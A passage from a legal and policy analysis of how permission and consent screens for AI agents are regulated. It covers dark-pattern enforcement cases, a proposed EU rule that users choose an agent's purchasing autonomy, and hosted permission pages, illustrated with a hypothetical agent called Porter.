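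The FTC invoked both laws against Amazon over its Prime subscription. As Manikandan recounts, the complaint described checkout pages that repeatedly asked customers to join and obscured the way to decline. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, and the name became one of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the case. In September 2025 Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, which Rijo breaks down into a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon must also show a clear button for declining, explain the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and retain an outside monitor. Amazon had argued that the FTC was enforcing a ban on dark patterns that doesn't exist in law, and the settlement leaves that argument undecided.

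ROSCA would apply to a subscription to Porter, including a free trial that turns into a paid plan. It ordinarily wouldn't apply to permission to make single purchases, because that permission alone creates no recurring charge.

California's privacy rules come closest to the French approach. They don't count agreement obtained through manipulative design as consent, and they say the path to the more private choice must not be longer than the path to the less private one. In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website's cookie tool took two steps to turn advertising cookies off and one to turn them on. Honda had also demanded more information than it needed to act on privacy requests. The agency ordered it to simplify the request process and consult a user experience specialist.

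The Californian rule has limited reach because the state's law mostly lets people opt out of certain uses of their data and requires consent for only some of them. A vendor whose agent reads mail just to do its job may therefore never need consent in the legal sense. But the idea is spreading. Rijo reports that Colorado and Connecticut copied California's definition, and that a 2026 FTC order against the data company Kochava treats consent as void if an interface subverted the person's autonomy to get it, though that order binds only Kochava.

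### The position in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's conditions for consent when it left the EU. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without going to court first. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took the position that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. A vendor therefore can't blame the agent's autonomy for how it used someone's mail, but this position doesn't settle what a permission screen has to look like.

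### Whether penalties changed the screens

Regulators act more slowly than the companies they supervise. The table lists the cases with a known starting date and outcome.

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL and Google | Inspection, June 2021 | December 2021 | 7 months | €150 million |
| CNIL and Facebook | Inspection, April 2021 | December 2021 | Almost 9 months | €60 million |
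| California and Honda | Review of carmakers, July 2023 | March 2025 | About 20 months | $632,500 |
| European Commission and X | Formal proceedings, December 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years | €120 million |
| CNIL and Shein | Inspection, August 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years | €150 million |
| FTC and Amazon | Lawsuit, June 2023 | Settlement, September 2025 | 2 years 3 months | $2.5 billion |
| CNIL and Google | Complaint, August 2022 | September 2025 | 3 years | €325 million |

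These times are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. Anthropic took less than five months to turn auto mode from an optional preview into the default. A vendor may well replace a permission screen several times before a regulator decides whether the original was lawful.

Most of these penalties are also small for the companies that pay them. Google's parent company had a turnover of more than $182 billion in 2020, and Facebook's had nearly $86 billion. The fines of December 2021 were less than 0.1% of those sums, although the CNIL could have fined the companies up to 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the CNIL, because the turnover figures are worldwide and it was penalising only what the companies did to people in France.

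The invented vendor earns an extra $100,000 a month by steering people towards allowing purchases without approval, which comes to $3.6 million over three years. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $36 million for the design to lose money on average, and a fine like Honda's would be far too small. Refunds on the scale of Amazon's deter better because they grow with the number of people affected.

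According to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the share of the 1,000 most popular French websites that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. The share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%. The CNIL credits these changes to its own campaign of checking websites, ordering changes and imposing fines during that period.

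That result is encouraging, but the regulator was assessing its own work, and without a comparison country nobody can tell how much would have changed anyway. It also measures cookies that websites set before users made any choice, so it doesn't show whether refusing became easier. Where refusing did become easier, other kinds of steering remained, as in the German dialogs that included an option to refuse but highlighted the option to accept.

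Orders may have done more than fines. The CNIL issued 94 orders after 125 online checks, and closed them once the websites had fixed the problems. It imposed only eight fines for cookies between 2020 and 2022, totalling €421 million. CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* describes one round of about thirty orders, which gave companies and public bodies a month to comply, a useful timescale for software that changes every few weeks.

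Google's history shows the limits of both. It improved the information it gave users after the 2020 fine, and it added an easy way to refuse during the investigation that led to the 2025 fine. Each time it corrected one fault, the CNIL found another on a different screen or in a different part of the same screen. The CNIL called Google negligent in 2025 because of the two earlier fines.

French survey data offer some reassurance to vendors who fear that users will refuse most permissions on a fair screen. In June 2022, after the CNIL had begun enforcing the rule that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them, 59% of respondents said they accepted cookies and 39% said they refused. The share who said they accepted targeted advertising rose from 44% in December 2019 to 52%. People may not always act as they tell a survey they do.

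### Porter's set-up under these rules

Suppose Dana goes through the steered version of Porter's set-up, first in France and then in California. The table assumes that Porter is a paid product and that its vendor isn't an online platform.

| Design | In France | In California |
|---|---|---|
| One button connects mail, calendar, contacts and card | Probably unlawful for the contacts and card, which finding a ticket doesn't require | Arguable, because state law limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary |
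| "Full assistant", which may spend without asking, is preselected | Probably unlawful | Clearly unlawful if Porter charges her without informed consent |
| "Basic assistant" is behind "More options" | Clearly unlawful where the vendor relies on her consent to use data; otherwise arguable | Unlawful where state law requires consent; otherwise arguable |
| Ticket prices disappear when she declines to store a card | Arguable, as a detriment for refusing | Arguable, and stronger if Porter claims it needs the card |
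| A message every Monday offers to end the interruptions | Arguable | No specific rule |
| "Disconnect" leaves the mail token working | Clearly unlawful if Porter keeps reading her mail on the strength of her consent | Clearly deceptive if the screen says that access has ended |

The clear cases in the table involve money, data or a false statement, but EU law leaves a gap even with money. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) points out that consumers must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, and that nobody has settled whether an agent can do so for them. If it can't, some purchases that Porter makes without asking may not bind Dana. That would protect her but make Porter much less useful to people who want it to shop for them. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could settle the question.

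CERRE also notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them. If Porter itself taps "Allow" on a misleading pop-up, the rules above are hard to apply, because they depend on what an average *person* would have understood.

The largest gap in existing law is for permissions that only let an agent do more without asking. Suppose Porter already works with Dana's front-door lock, and the preselected option lets it open the door for deliveries without asking. The permission gives the vendor hardly any new personal data and costs Dana nothing. The GDPR does little to restrict it, because the vendor can do everything the setting requires with data it lawfully holds. The cookie rules don't apply if Porter neither stores nor reads anything on her device. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act doesn't cover Porter's vendor,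 and the AI Act's ban doesn't cover a fixed screen. ROSCA applies only if there is a recurring charge, and California's symmetry rule applies only to privacy choices.

Two general rules might still help Dana. In France, a court could treat the choice of autonomy level as a transactional decision, since it determines how she uses a service she pays for. After the Italian ruling, though, she couldn't count on the court also finding the preselection aggressive. In the US, the FTC could call the screen unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that Dana couldn't reasonably have avoided. The vendor would answer that the safer setting was two taps away. If a stranger then walked in through the open door, the injury would be easy to prove, but the rule would have come too late to prevent it.

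### Whose access an agent's access is

In European law, as Rida explains, an agent has no legal personality. Its actions bind the user within the authority that the user gave it, and generally not beyond. Every permission Dana adds therefore increases the range of purchases and promises she must honour. If the vendor tricked her into adding it, she can plead mistake or fraud, but she would have to prove it.

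An American court has attributed an agent's actions to its user in a different context. The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's website, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, reasoning that the assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop.

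The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. In the court's opinion, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, looked closely at how the assistant works:

1. The user gives it a task, and the browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
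3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next, and the browser carries them out.

The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "access" as entering the computer itself. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the assistant is a tool rather than a "whoever", so on these facts the user enters Amazon's computers. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

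Smith limited the ruling in several ways. It concerns only a preliminary order, it applies only to the two hacking laws, and it might not hold if a company controlled its agent more tightly. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including in tort (the law of civil wrongs). Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon's latest attempt failed on 10 September.

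Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers of greater legal risk for agents that don't go through the user's computer. When Porter connects to a mailbox through OAuth, its own servers may present the token to the mail provider, so the court's reasoning wouldn't transfer directly. But unlike Amazon, the mail provider has agreed to the connection.

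The case was a dispute between a website and a vendor, and the opinion doesn't cover how Perplexity's users came to give the assistant its permissions. The ruling gives vendors no general defence that the user was the one who acted, though they may cite it for that when something goes wrong. If more courts treat the agent's access as the user's, they will need to know what the user agreed to, and the main evidence will often be a permission screen that the vendor designed.

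## The EU proposal to make users choose an agent's level of autonomy

The European Union may soon stop vendors from setting an agent's autonomy level by default, at least for purchases. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Its Article 26 would make people choose, when they first use an agent, how often it must ask them before it concludes a contract.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It keeps the substance of the directive and adds rules on matters such as manipulative design, influencers and subscriptions. Like the directive, it would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, so it would apply to Porter's vendor even if the vendor stayed in California.

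The Act is not yet law. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, will now discuss it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that neither had taken a position by 12 November. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. If the two institutions take two years to agree, which would not be unusual, vendors won't have to comply until late 2029. An inspector who opens accounts at the end of 2027 would see the Act's influence only in products whose vendors had made changes early.

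### What a vendor would have to do

Article 26 covers traders that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, says this includes a shop's own assistant, an independent agent that buys from many shops, and software that only reorders household supplies. The definition doesn't depend on the one in the AI Act. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition may cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. An agent is still covered if its user approves every purchase.

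Suppose that the Act applies and Dana has just installed Porter:

1. The first time she uses it, she must actively choose one of three settings. Porter asks her before every contract, before those that meet criteria she sets, or never. Her criteria could include a maximum price or a date on which her choice expires.
2. The vendor confirms her choice on a durable medium, such as an email she can keep.
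3. She can change the setting at any time, and the vendor must make the controls easy to reach and understand.
4. When the setting calls for her confirmation, Porter first shows her the key facts about the contract, including the price and who is selling.
5. If the vendor receives payment for proposing the contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, Porter must disclose this and wait for her confirmation, even if she chose never to be asked.

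Dana keeps her consumer rights under all three settings. She could still return most things Porter bought online without asking her, because EU law already gives her 14 days to change her mind.

Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a deal. Before the proposal, CERRE pointed out that many agents will deal with shops through direct connections between programs, which have no buttons or prominent notices. Relaxing the duties makes sense there, but consumers then depend more on Article 26 for protection. If Dana has chosen never to be asked, the contract may bind her before anyone has read the terms.

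### Banned designs, evasion and fines

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows the Digital Services Act, but this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including Porter's vendor.

An annex lists ten manipulative designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to show their effect. According to Dolejš, they include creating false impressions of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could extend the list by delegated act, which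 is faster than passing a new law and would help with products whose screens change every few months.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 29 as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's chapter on digital fairness. That chapter includes Article 26, and any breach of the chapter automatically counts as an unfair practice.

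The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. In coordinated cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) attributes the 6% fines to a separate reform of enforcement. The Commission's new powers depend on that companion regulation, so both texts have to pass.

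Six percent of the 2020 turnover of Google's parent is almost $11 billion, but actual fines would probably be far below the maximum, as the French cookie fines were.

### A fair screen and one that steers

The vendor would still write the question. The table shows two ways Porter could present the three-way choice to Dana. Both include everything Article 26 requires at first use.

| | Fair version | Steering version |
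|---|---|---|
| Question | "When should Porter ask you before it buys something?" | "How much help would you like?" |
| Confirm every contract | "Every time. You see the price and the seller first." | "Supervised. Porter has to interrupt you, and prices may rise while it waits." |
| Confirm some | "Sometimes. Ask me above €50, or if I haven't used the shop before." She can edit both rules. | "Custom. Build your own rules." This opens a form with twelve empty fields. |
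| Confirm none | "Never. If Porter buys the wrong thing, you'll find out from the receipt." | "Hands-free. Porter handles it, and you keep all your consumer rights." |
| Layout | Three equal buttons, none selected | A bright green "Hands-free" button above two grey ones, none selected |
| Later | Porter reminds everyone of their setting after ten purchases | Porter offers "Hands-free" every month to those who chose something else |

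The steering version is harder to challenge because every statement in it could be true. A regulator could most easily challenge the monthly offer, because the list bans repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The vendor might reply that one message a month is a reminder, but the vendor sends it only to people who chose the more cautious settings.

The twelve-field form is harder to classify. The ban on complicated refusals may not cover it, since someone who wants Porter to ask about some purchases isn't refusing anything. Article 29 fits better, because the form makes one of the three compulsory options tiresome to use.

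The regulator would probably have to judge the green button and the flattering names under the general ban. The two grey options are legible, so "Hands-free" doesn't look like the only choice, and "Supervised" is unflattering without calling caution a mistake. The regulator would need to show that the design is likely to materially distort people's behaviour. The vendor could cite the cookie experiment in which highlighting made little difference.

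It could also argue that choosing a setting isn't economic behaviour at all. The draft would weaken that argument because, as Sibony and colleagues note, it counts even continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

A test could settle whether the design distorts users' choices. Suppose the vendor shows each version to 1,000 new users picked at random, and 300 of those who see the fair screen choose never to be asked, compared with 450 of those who see the steering screen. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 19. "Materially" has no numerical threshold, but a vendor would struggle to call that difference immaterial. Without such a test, Article 10 would probably remove the monthly offer but leave the button and the names in place.

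Even so, the manipulation that remained would be much milder than preselecting "Full assistant". The best argument for Article 26 is that requiring an active choice rules out preselection, which had the largest measured effect in the cookie experiments.

The rule also exposes every user to the design of the question, because nobody can skip it. If a design raises the share of users who grant autonomy by even five percentage points, 50,000 more users in every million grant it.

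The legislators could reduce this risk by fixing the labels, order and size of the three options. EU law already regulates the button people press to accept an obligation to pay. CERRE warns that precise rules about button text and font size lose value as software takes over transactions, but that objection is weak here because a person has to make this choice, whatever software does afterwards. However, a standard screen would work poorly for voice assistants, and any mistakes in the official wording would be hard to correct.

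### Actions that aren't contracts

The three-way choice concerns contracts, so it covers some of Porter's work and misses much of the rest.

| What Porter does | Would Dana's choice cover it? |
|---|---|
| Orders a kettle | Yes |
| Emails a hotel to accept its price for a room | Yes in principle, if Porter recognises that the email concludes a contract |
| Buys travel insurance | No, because Article 26 excludes financial services |
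| Cancels her gym membership | Probably not, because this ends a contract |
| Reads her mail or passes a document to another app | No |
| Deletes a folder | No |
| Opens the front door for a delivery | No |

Dana can return a kettle, but she can't recover a folder that Porter has permanently deleted. Article 26 therefore gives her the most control over actions for which she already has a remedy.

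One could reply that consumer law is about commerce and other laws deal with the rest. This is true of reading mail and sharing documents, which data protection law covers, and of insurance, which has its own rules. Article 10 would also apply to the screens on which Dana grants these permissions, if their design distorts her economic behaviour. But it would only forbid the vendor from manipulating her choice about deletions, not require it to offer her that choice.

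A vendor could thus comply with Article 26 and still start everyone in a mode that deletes files without asking. Anthropic, for example, could switch Claude Code to its new default under the Act without asking users to choose, because editing files and running commands rarely conclude a contract. A vendor could also treat "Hands-free" as permission to delete files and send messages, although Dana answered a question about buying.

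Extending the choice to actions that people can't undo would close most of the gap. Users would have to answer at least one more question at set-up, and vendors would argue about what counts as irreversible, since many services keep deleted files for a month. But the second question could use the same three answers, and it would cover the harm that a right to return goods can't repair.

### Choosing before experience, confirming out of habit

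CERRE welcomes the attention to set-up, because users now make the important decision there. But they make it before they know how the agent behaves. Dana answers before she has seen Porter buy anything, and someone who has never used an agent doesn't know whether it will confuse a single ticket with a return.

The right to change the setting only partly addresses this objection. People tend to leave settings alone, and those who most need to change them may not notice the agent's mistakes. The middle option addresses it better because Dana's criteria can include an expiry date. She could let Porter buy without asking for 30 days, then decide again knowing what it did.

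Vendors could make this easier by offering "Ask me for the first ten purchases, then let me choose again" as a ready-made version of the middle option. The legislators could also require vendors to ask the question before the agent's first contract instead of at first use. Dana would then answer while looking at a specific train ticket and its price, and people who never want Porter to buy anything wouldn't have to answer.

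Before the proposal came out, CERRE suggested a stronger protection, under which agents might have to seek fresh confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product, whatever the user had chosen. Article 26, as Legal 500 describes it, leaves such limits to the consumer. If Dana chooses never to be asked, Porter can book a €4,000 holiday without checking with her. A compulsory limit would annoy some people who knew what they were doing, but confirming a rare, expensive purchase takes only seconds, and a mistake could cost a month's wages.

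The opposite worry is that people who choose to confirm everything will stop reading the prompts, as users of coding agents do, but purchases are much less frequent. At three a week, Dana would need about four months to reach the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers refused the fewest dangerous commands. Each confirmation would also show a price and a seller, which are easier for her to judge than a shell command. She could still start approving out of habit if Porter asks her to confirm weekly groceries item by item, or if "contract" turns out to include every free account it opens for her.

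Fatigue is therefore a weaker objection to Article 26 than to approval prompts in general. But no experiment has tested confirmations at this pace, and people also approve routine payments in banking apps quickly.

### When the vendor earns money from the purchase

The rule on conflicts of interest builds on the model rules for digital assistants that the European Law Institute (ELI, 2025) adopted in April 2025. CERRE notes that Article 12 of those rules requires vendors to disclose possible conflicts. The Commission's proposal goes further, and Legal 500 describes it as making autonomy "the privilege of the unconflicted". Besides the disclosure, Porter would have to stop and wait for an answer.

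This could reduce what vendors gain from steering. The invented vendor's steering earns it an extra $100,000 a month in commission. Under Article 26, Porter would have to ask users about every purchase that pays a commission, whatever their setting, so moving them to "Hands-free" would bring in much less. The vendor would still want users to store a card and approve purchases, but it would have little reason to influence which setting they choose.

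Vendors funded by subscriptions would gain an advantage, since only their agents could buy without interrupting the user. If 80% of Porter's purchases came from shops that pay commission, people who had chosen never to be asked would still get a prompt for each of those purchases. Some vendors might give up commissions to avoid this. Others might raise their prices, which would hurt people who prefer a free agent and don't mind sponsored purchases.

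The experiment with a "Sponsored" label suggests that the disclosure may have less effect than the pause. Dana would also learn little about a particular purchase from a message that appears on nearly every one. She would learn more from a comparison, such as "This shop pays us. The same kettle costs €6 less at one that doesn't." Article 26 doesn't appear to require such a comparison.

It is also unclear how the rule would treat a shop's own assistant, since the shop always has an interest in selling its own goods. If that interest counts as a conflict, the assistant could never buy without asking the user. If it doesn't, the rule would burden independent agents but leave large retailers free to run autonomous ones, even though retailers have the most obvious reason to make their assistants favour their own products.

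### Reactions to the proposal

Christoph Busch, the law professor who wrote the CERRE paper, calls the articles on agents the most innovative part of the proposal, according to Dolejš. He sees the disclosure duty as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents". His approval carries less weight than an outsider's because he helped draft the ELI model rules and the Commission's impact assessment relies on his work. But the Commission hasn't visibly adopted all his ideas. Tamim (2025) reports in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* that he also wanted agents to record the reasons for their decisions and let people override them.

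Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list of banned designs but thinks the Act leaves too much work to users. She mainly criticizes Article 17, on addictive features such as autoplay, which largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made choosing so tedious that people blamed the law.

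She leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but her argument partly applies to them. Article 26 also relies on people to protect themselves, and a vendor could defend a reckless agent by pointing out that the user had chosen "Never". The comparison with cookies is less convincing, because people meet new banners on website after website but would answer this question only once for each agent. Article 26 is also stricter than an off switch, because the vendor can't choose the default.

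Sibony and colleagues cautiously favour the proposal. They support letting the Commission update the list of banned designs and would extend this power to offline practices. They also find the Act's title misleading, because it would cover shops and doorstep sellers too. They reserve judgement on agents and ask whether the proposal can deliver a high level of protection.

Consumer groups had asked for rules like these. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese group DECO, called for clearer definitions of "consent" and "automated contract", along with fairness by design and by default. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a checklist from the European umbrella group BEUC, included clearer rules on AI contracting, and BEUC supported the proposal just before it was published. Fairness by default could mean a stronger rule than Article 26, under which Porter asks before every purchase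 until Dana decides otherwise. That would protect people who choose carelessly just to get past the screen, but it would also give vendors a reason to nag everyone who hadn't yet changed the setting.

*Digital Fairness Act* (EUbusiness, 2026) carries a statement in which Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe ask legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps in the law, and to spare compliant businesses unnecessary burdens. Article 26 seems to fill such a gap, since no existing EU rule requires vendors to ask users how much an agent may buy on its own. A fairer complaint concerns the timetable, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers 12 months short for a law that would require companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces. For agents, though, the change is small because it involves only one screen and a settings page.

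## Permission pages hosted by a party other than the vendor

Even under Article 26, Porter's vendor would write the question that Dana answers. A hosted permission page would take that job away from the vendor. Porter would request permissions from a fixed list, and another party, the host, would display the page, record Dana's answer and enforce it where it can. The vendor couldn't preselect an option or hide the option to refuse, because it wouldn't control the page's design.

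Mail providers already host the OAuth pages on which people connect a mailbox, and phones display a standard prompt when an app requests microphone access. But OAuth pages don't show the agent's autonomy level, and vendors can still press people to agree to everything, as OpenAI does with its "Select all" instruction.

### Who could host the page

| Host | What it can see | What it controls | What it can enforce | Its own interest |
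|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service whose data Porter wants, such as the mail provider | Each request Porter makes to that service | The page and the list of permissions | It can reject a request or cancel the token | It may offer a rival agent |
| The operating system or browser | Much of what Porter does on the device | Access to files, the microphone and other apps | It can block actions on the device, but not on Porter's servers | Its maker may offer a rival agent |
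| A regulated intermediary | Permissions across many services | The page and the record | Little, unless services accept only its tokens | Depends on who pays it |
| A public body | Potentially everyone's permissions | The wording for all agents | Mainly fines | It wants people to use its scheme |

The host's ability to enforce the user's choices matters most. If Dana refuses to let Porter send mail, her mail provider can reject any message Porter tries to send. An intermediary can only record her refusal, unless the mail provider has agreed to check with it first.

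A public body could enforce her answer in the same way if the law made services accept only its tokens. But it would then hold a list of everyone who lets software into their mail, bank account or medical records, which thieves and governments would want. It is therefore better suited to writing the page than to hosting it. The most practical arrangement is probably for a regulator to word the page and for the service to display it for mail and payments, while the operating system displays it for files and sensors.

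### A neutral page for Porter

Suppose Dana asks Porter to find her train tickets and forward them to her sister. Porter needs to read her mail and send one message. Her mail provider could show this page:

| Fixed wording | Dana's choices |
|---|---|
| "Porter could read every message in your mailbox, including old ones." | Allow / Don't allow |
| "Porter could send mail in your name." | Don't allow / Show me each message first / Allow without asking |
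| "Whatever you allow ends in 90 days." | Keep this date / Choose an earlier one |

The buttons have the same size and colour, and none is preselected. Porter can choose only from a list of reasons, such as "to find bookings". Dana can answer the two requests differently, and "Continue" works only once she has answered both.

With the middle option for sending, Dana sets part of Porter's autonomy level on the hosted page. The mail provider could hold each message from Porter until Dana approves it on the provider's own screen, much as some banks hold an online card payment until the customer confirms it in the bank's app. Porter couldn't then skip the approval step, whatever its own settings were.

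The request would travel like this:

1. Porter sends the host its registered identifier, the two permissions it wants and the code for its reason. It sends no text or design.
2. The host checks the registration and builds the page from the fixed wording.
3. Dana signs in to the host and answers. Porter can't see or change the page.
4. The host records what she allowed and refused, and gives Porter a token that covers only what she allowed and stops working after 90 days.
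5. Dana gets a receipt listing both answers, the end date and a link for changing them. The host also keeps a copy in her account settings, because an agent with access to her mailbox might be able to delete the emailed one.
6. Whenever Porter uses the token, the host checks the action against her answers.

The host can also limit nagging. If Dana refuses to let Porter send mail, the host could reject new requests for that permission for a month, unless she starts one herself.

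### Banks as hosts

Open banking has used hosted pages for years. In the UK and the EU, someone who wants a budgeting app to see their transactions agrees in the app, then signs in on a page that belongs to the bank. But EU technical rules forbid banks from adding their own checks of the customer's consent, because a bank could use them to scare customers away from its competitors. So the bank mostly confirms who the customer is, and the app writes the request for consent.

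Australia divides the work in a similar way under its Consumer Data Right, which lets people send their banking and energy data to accredited companies. The company asks for consent on its own screens. The bank then checks the customer's identity and hosts a final page. Consumer Data Standards' *Authorise* explains that the customer can select which accounts to share on this page. According to a checklist from the scheme's Data Standards Body, the bank may not use the page to add requirements, give or request extra information, offer other services or refer to other documents. Similar bans would stop Porter's mail provider from advertising its own assistant next to the "Allow" button.

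But the Australian page comes too late to prevent most steering, because customers have already agreed to the kinds of data, the uses and the duration on a screen that the requesting company designed. For Porter, those choices would have to be on the hosted page.

Australia relaxed its rules for the company's screens in November 2024, as the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) sets out. Companies may now let customers consent to the collection, use and disclosure of their data with one action. They may also select the data, recipients and duration in advance, in which case the customer can only accept everything or give up the service. Consent to direct marketing must still be separate. Companies now give instructions for withdrawing consent in the receipt instead of the request, but they must still tell customers in the request that they can withdraw.

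A good argument for the change is that a switch for reading mail offers no real choice if Porter can't find tickets without reading mail. The rules therefore let companies bundle only what is "reasonably needed" for the service, and the Australian Treasury explains that a consent being useful to the company isn't enough to justify bundling it.

The law firm Mills Oakley (2024), which assessed the proposal's effect on privacy, pointed out that a company's own business practices and technical design often determine which disclosures it needs. Porter's vendor, for example, could build the ticket search so that it doesn't run without the contact list. Mills Oakley suggested a right to object to a bundle, which would require the company to explain why each part was essential. Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC (2024), warned that large bundles would make consent harder to understand and could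 make it less voluntary. Consumer groups opposed both bundling and preselection in Financial Rights Legal Centre's *CDR rules* (2024), and asked for the rules themselves to ban manipulative design.

The Australian Treasury's announcement *Consumer Data Right rule changes to drive consumer take up* (2024) gives higher uptake as a reason for simplifying consent. A public body that wants its scheme to succeed can therefore have much the same interest in quick consent as a vendor.

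No published test shows whether the Australian pages steer people. The Data Standards Body's *Patterns in the dark* calls informed consent "the key asset" of the scheme and says the body commissioned a study of its vulnerability to manipulative design. The resulting report, by Baumeister, Park and colleagues, in *Patterns in the Dark*, reviews earlier research and catalogues designs, but it doesn't test the scheme's screens on anyone. It supports the claim that manipulative designs generally influence people, but it can't show that a page hosted by a bank is better than one designed by the company that wants the data.

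Open banking also offers some guidance on expiry dates. Data61's *Consumer Data Standards* (2019), a report on user research for the Australian scheme, found that people would probably ignore reminders every 90 days that a consent was still active, and recommended a simpler way to renew. If people ignore reminders, an expiry date protects them better, because access ends when they do nothing, but it also cuts off people who wanted to continue. The UK at first made customers sign in at their bank again every 90 days, and many dropped out. In 2022 the regulator let the app ask them to reconfirm instead, so the request now comes from the company that benefits from a "yes". Porter's host could avoid both problems by showing one renewal page for all of Dana's agents, with the date each last used its access.

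### Signals from the browser

A browser can also send a person's answer to every website, so nobody has to display a permission page. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends websites an instruction not to sell or share the visitor's data, and California requires the businesses covered by its privacy law to obey it.

Many websites don't appear to honor a browser's opt-out. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) sent automated browsers with Californian internet addresses to 7,896 popular websites in late 2025. The advertising industry has two formats for recording a visitor's choice. Of the websites that used the older format, 46.6% recorded the opt-out, as did 47.2% of those that used the newer one. Most advertisers (82.7%) never received a record in either format. Whichever way the browser opted out, only 5% to 7% of websites stopped loading tracking pixels,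 the invisible images that report a visit. Some of the remaining tracking may be lawful, because California lets websites keep sharing data with companies that process it only on their behalf. The contracts with those companies are private, so outsiders can't check which tracking qualifies.

The results also seem to be improving. An earlier study that Aziz and Wilson cite found that in April 2024 only 15% of websites with the newer format recorded the opt-out, though the two studies used different samples.

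Dana's phone could similarly send every agent the signal "ask me before you spend money". But the vendor's software could ignore that signal, whereas Porter has no working token if Dana refuses permission on a hosted page. Signals are therefore more useful for giving the host Dana's usual preferences than for controlling the agent directly.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring most websites, but not those of media companies, to accept machine-readable choices about personal data. The larger browser makers would have to provide a way to set those choices. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. It would cover only consent to data use, so people couldn't use these settings to control whether an agent may unlock a door or delete a folder.

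Whoever sets the signal's default strongly influences it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studied how websites opt out of having their content used to train AI. When the company that supplied the website software turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' websites opted out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. If a browser came with "refuse all agents" already selected, the signal would likewise reflect the browser maker's choice more than Dana's.

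### Hosts that work for the vendor

Many websites hire a consent management platform, a company that supplies the consent dialog and records visitors' answers. This resembles a hosted permission page, except that the website chooses and pays the host. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) reports that these suppliers often boast of high consent rates, and describes many of them as selling "manipulation-as-a-service". *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) cites a study of the five largest suppliers, whose dialogs requested consent for a median of 315 companies at once.

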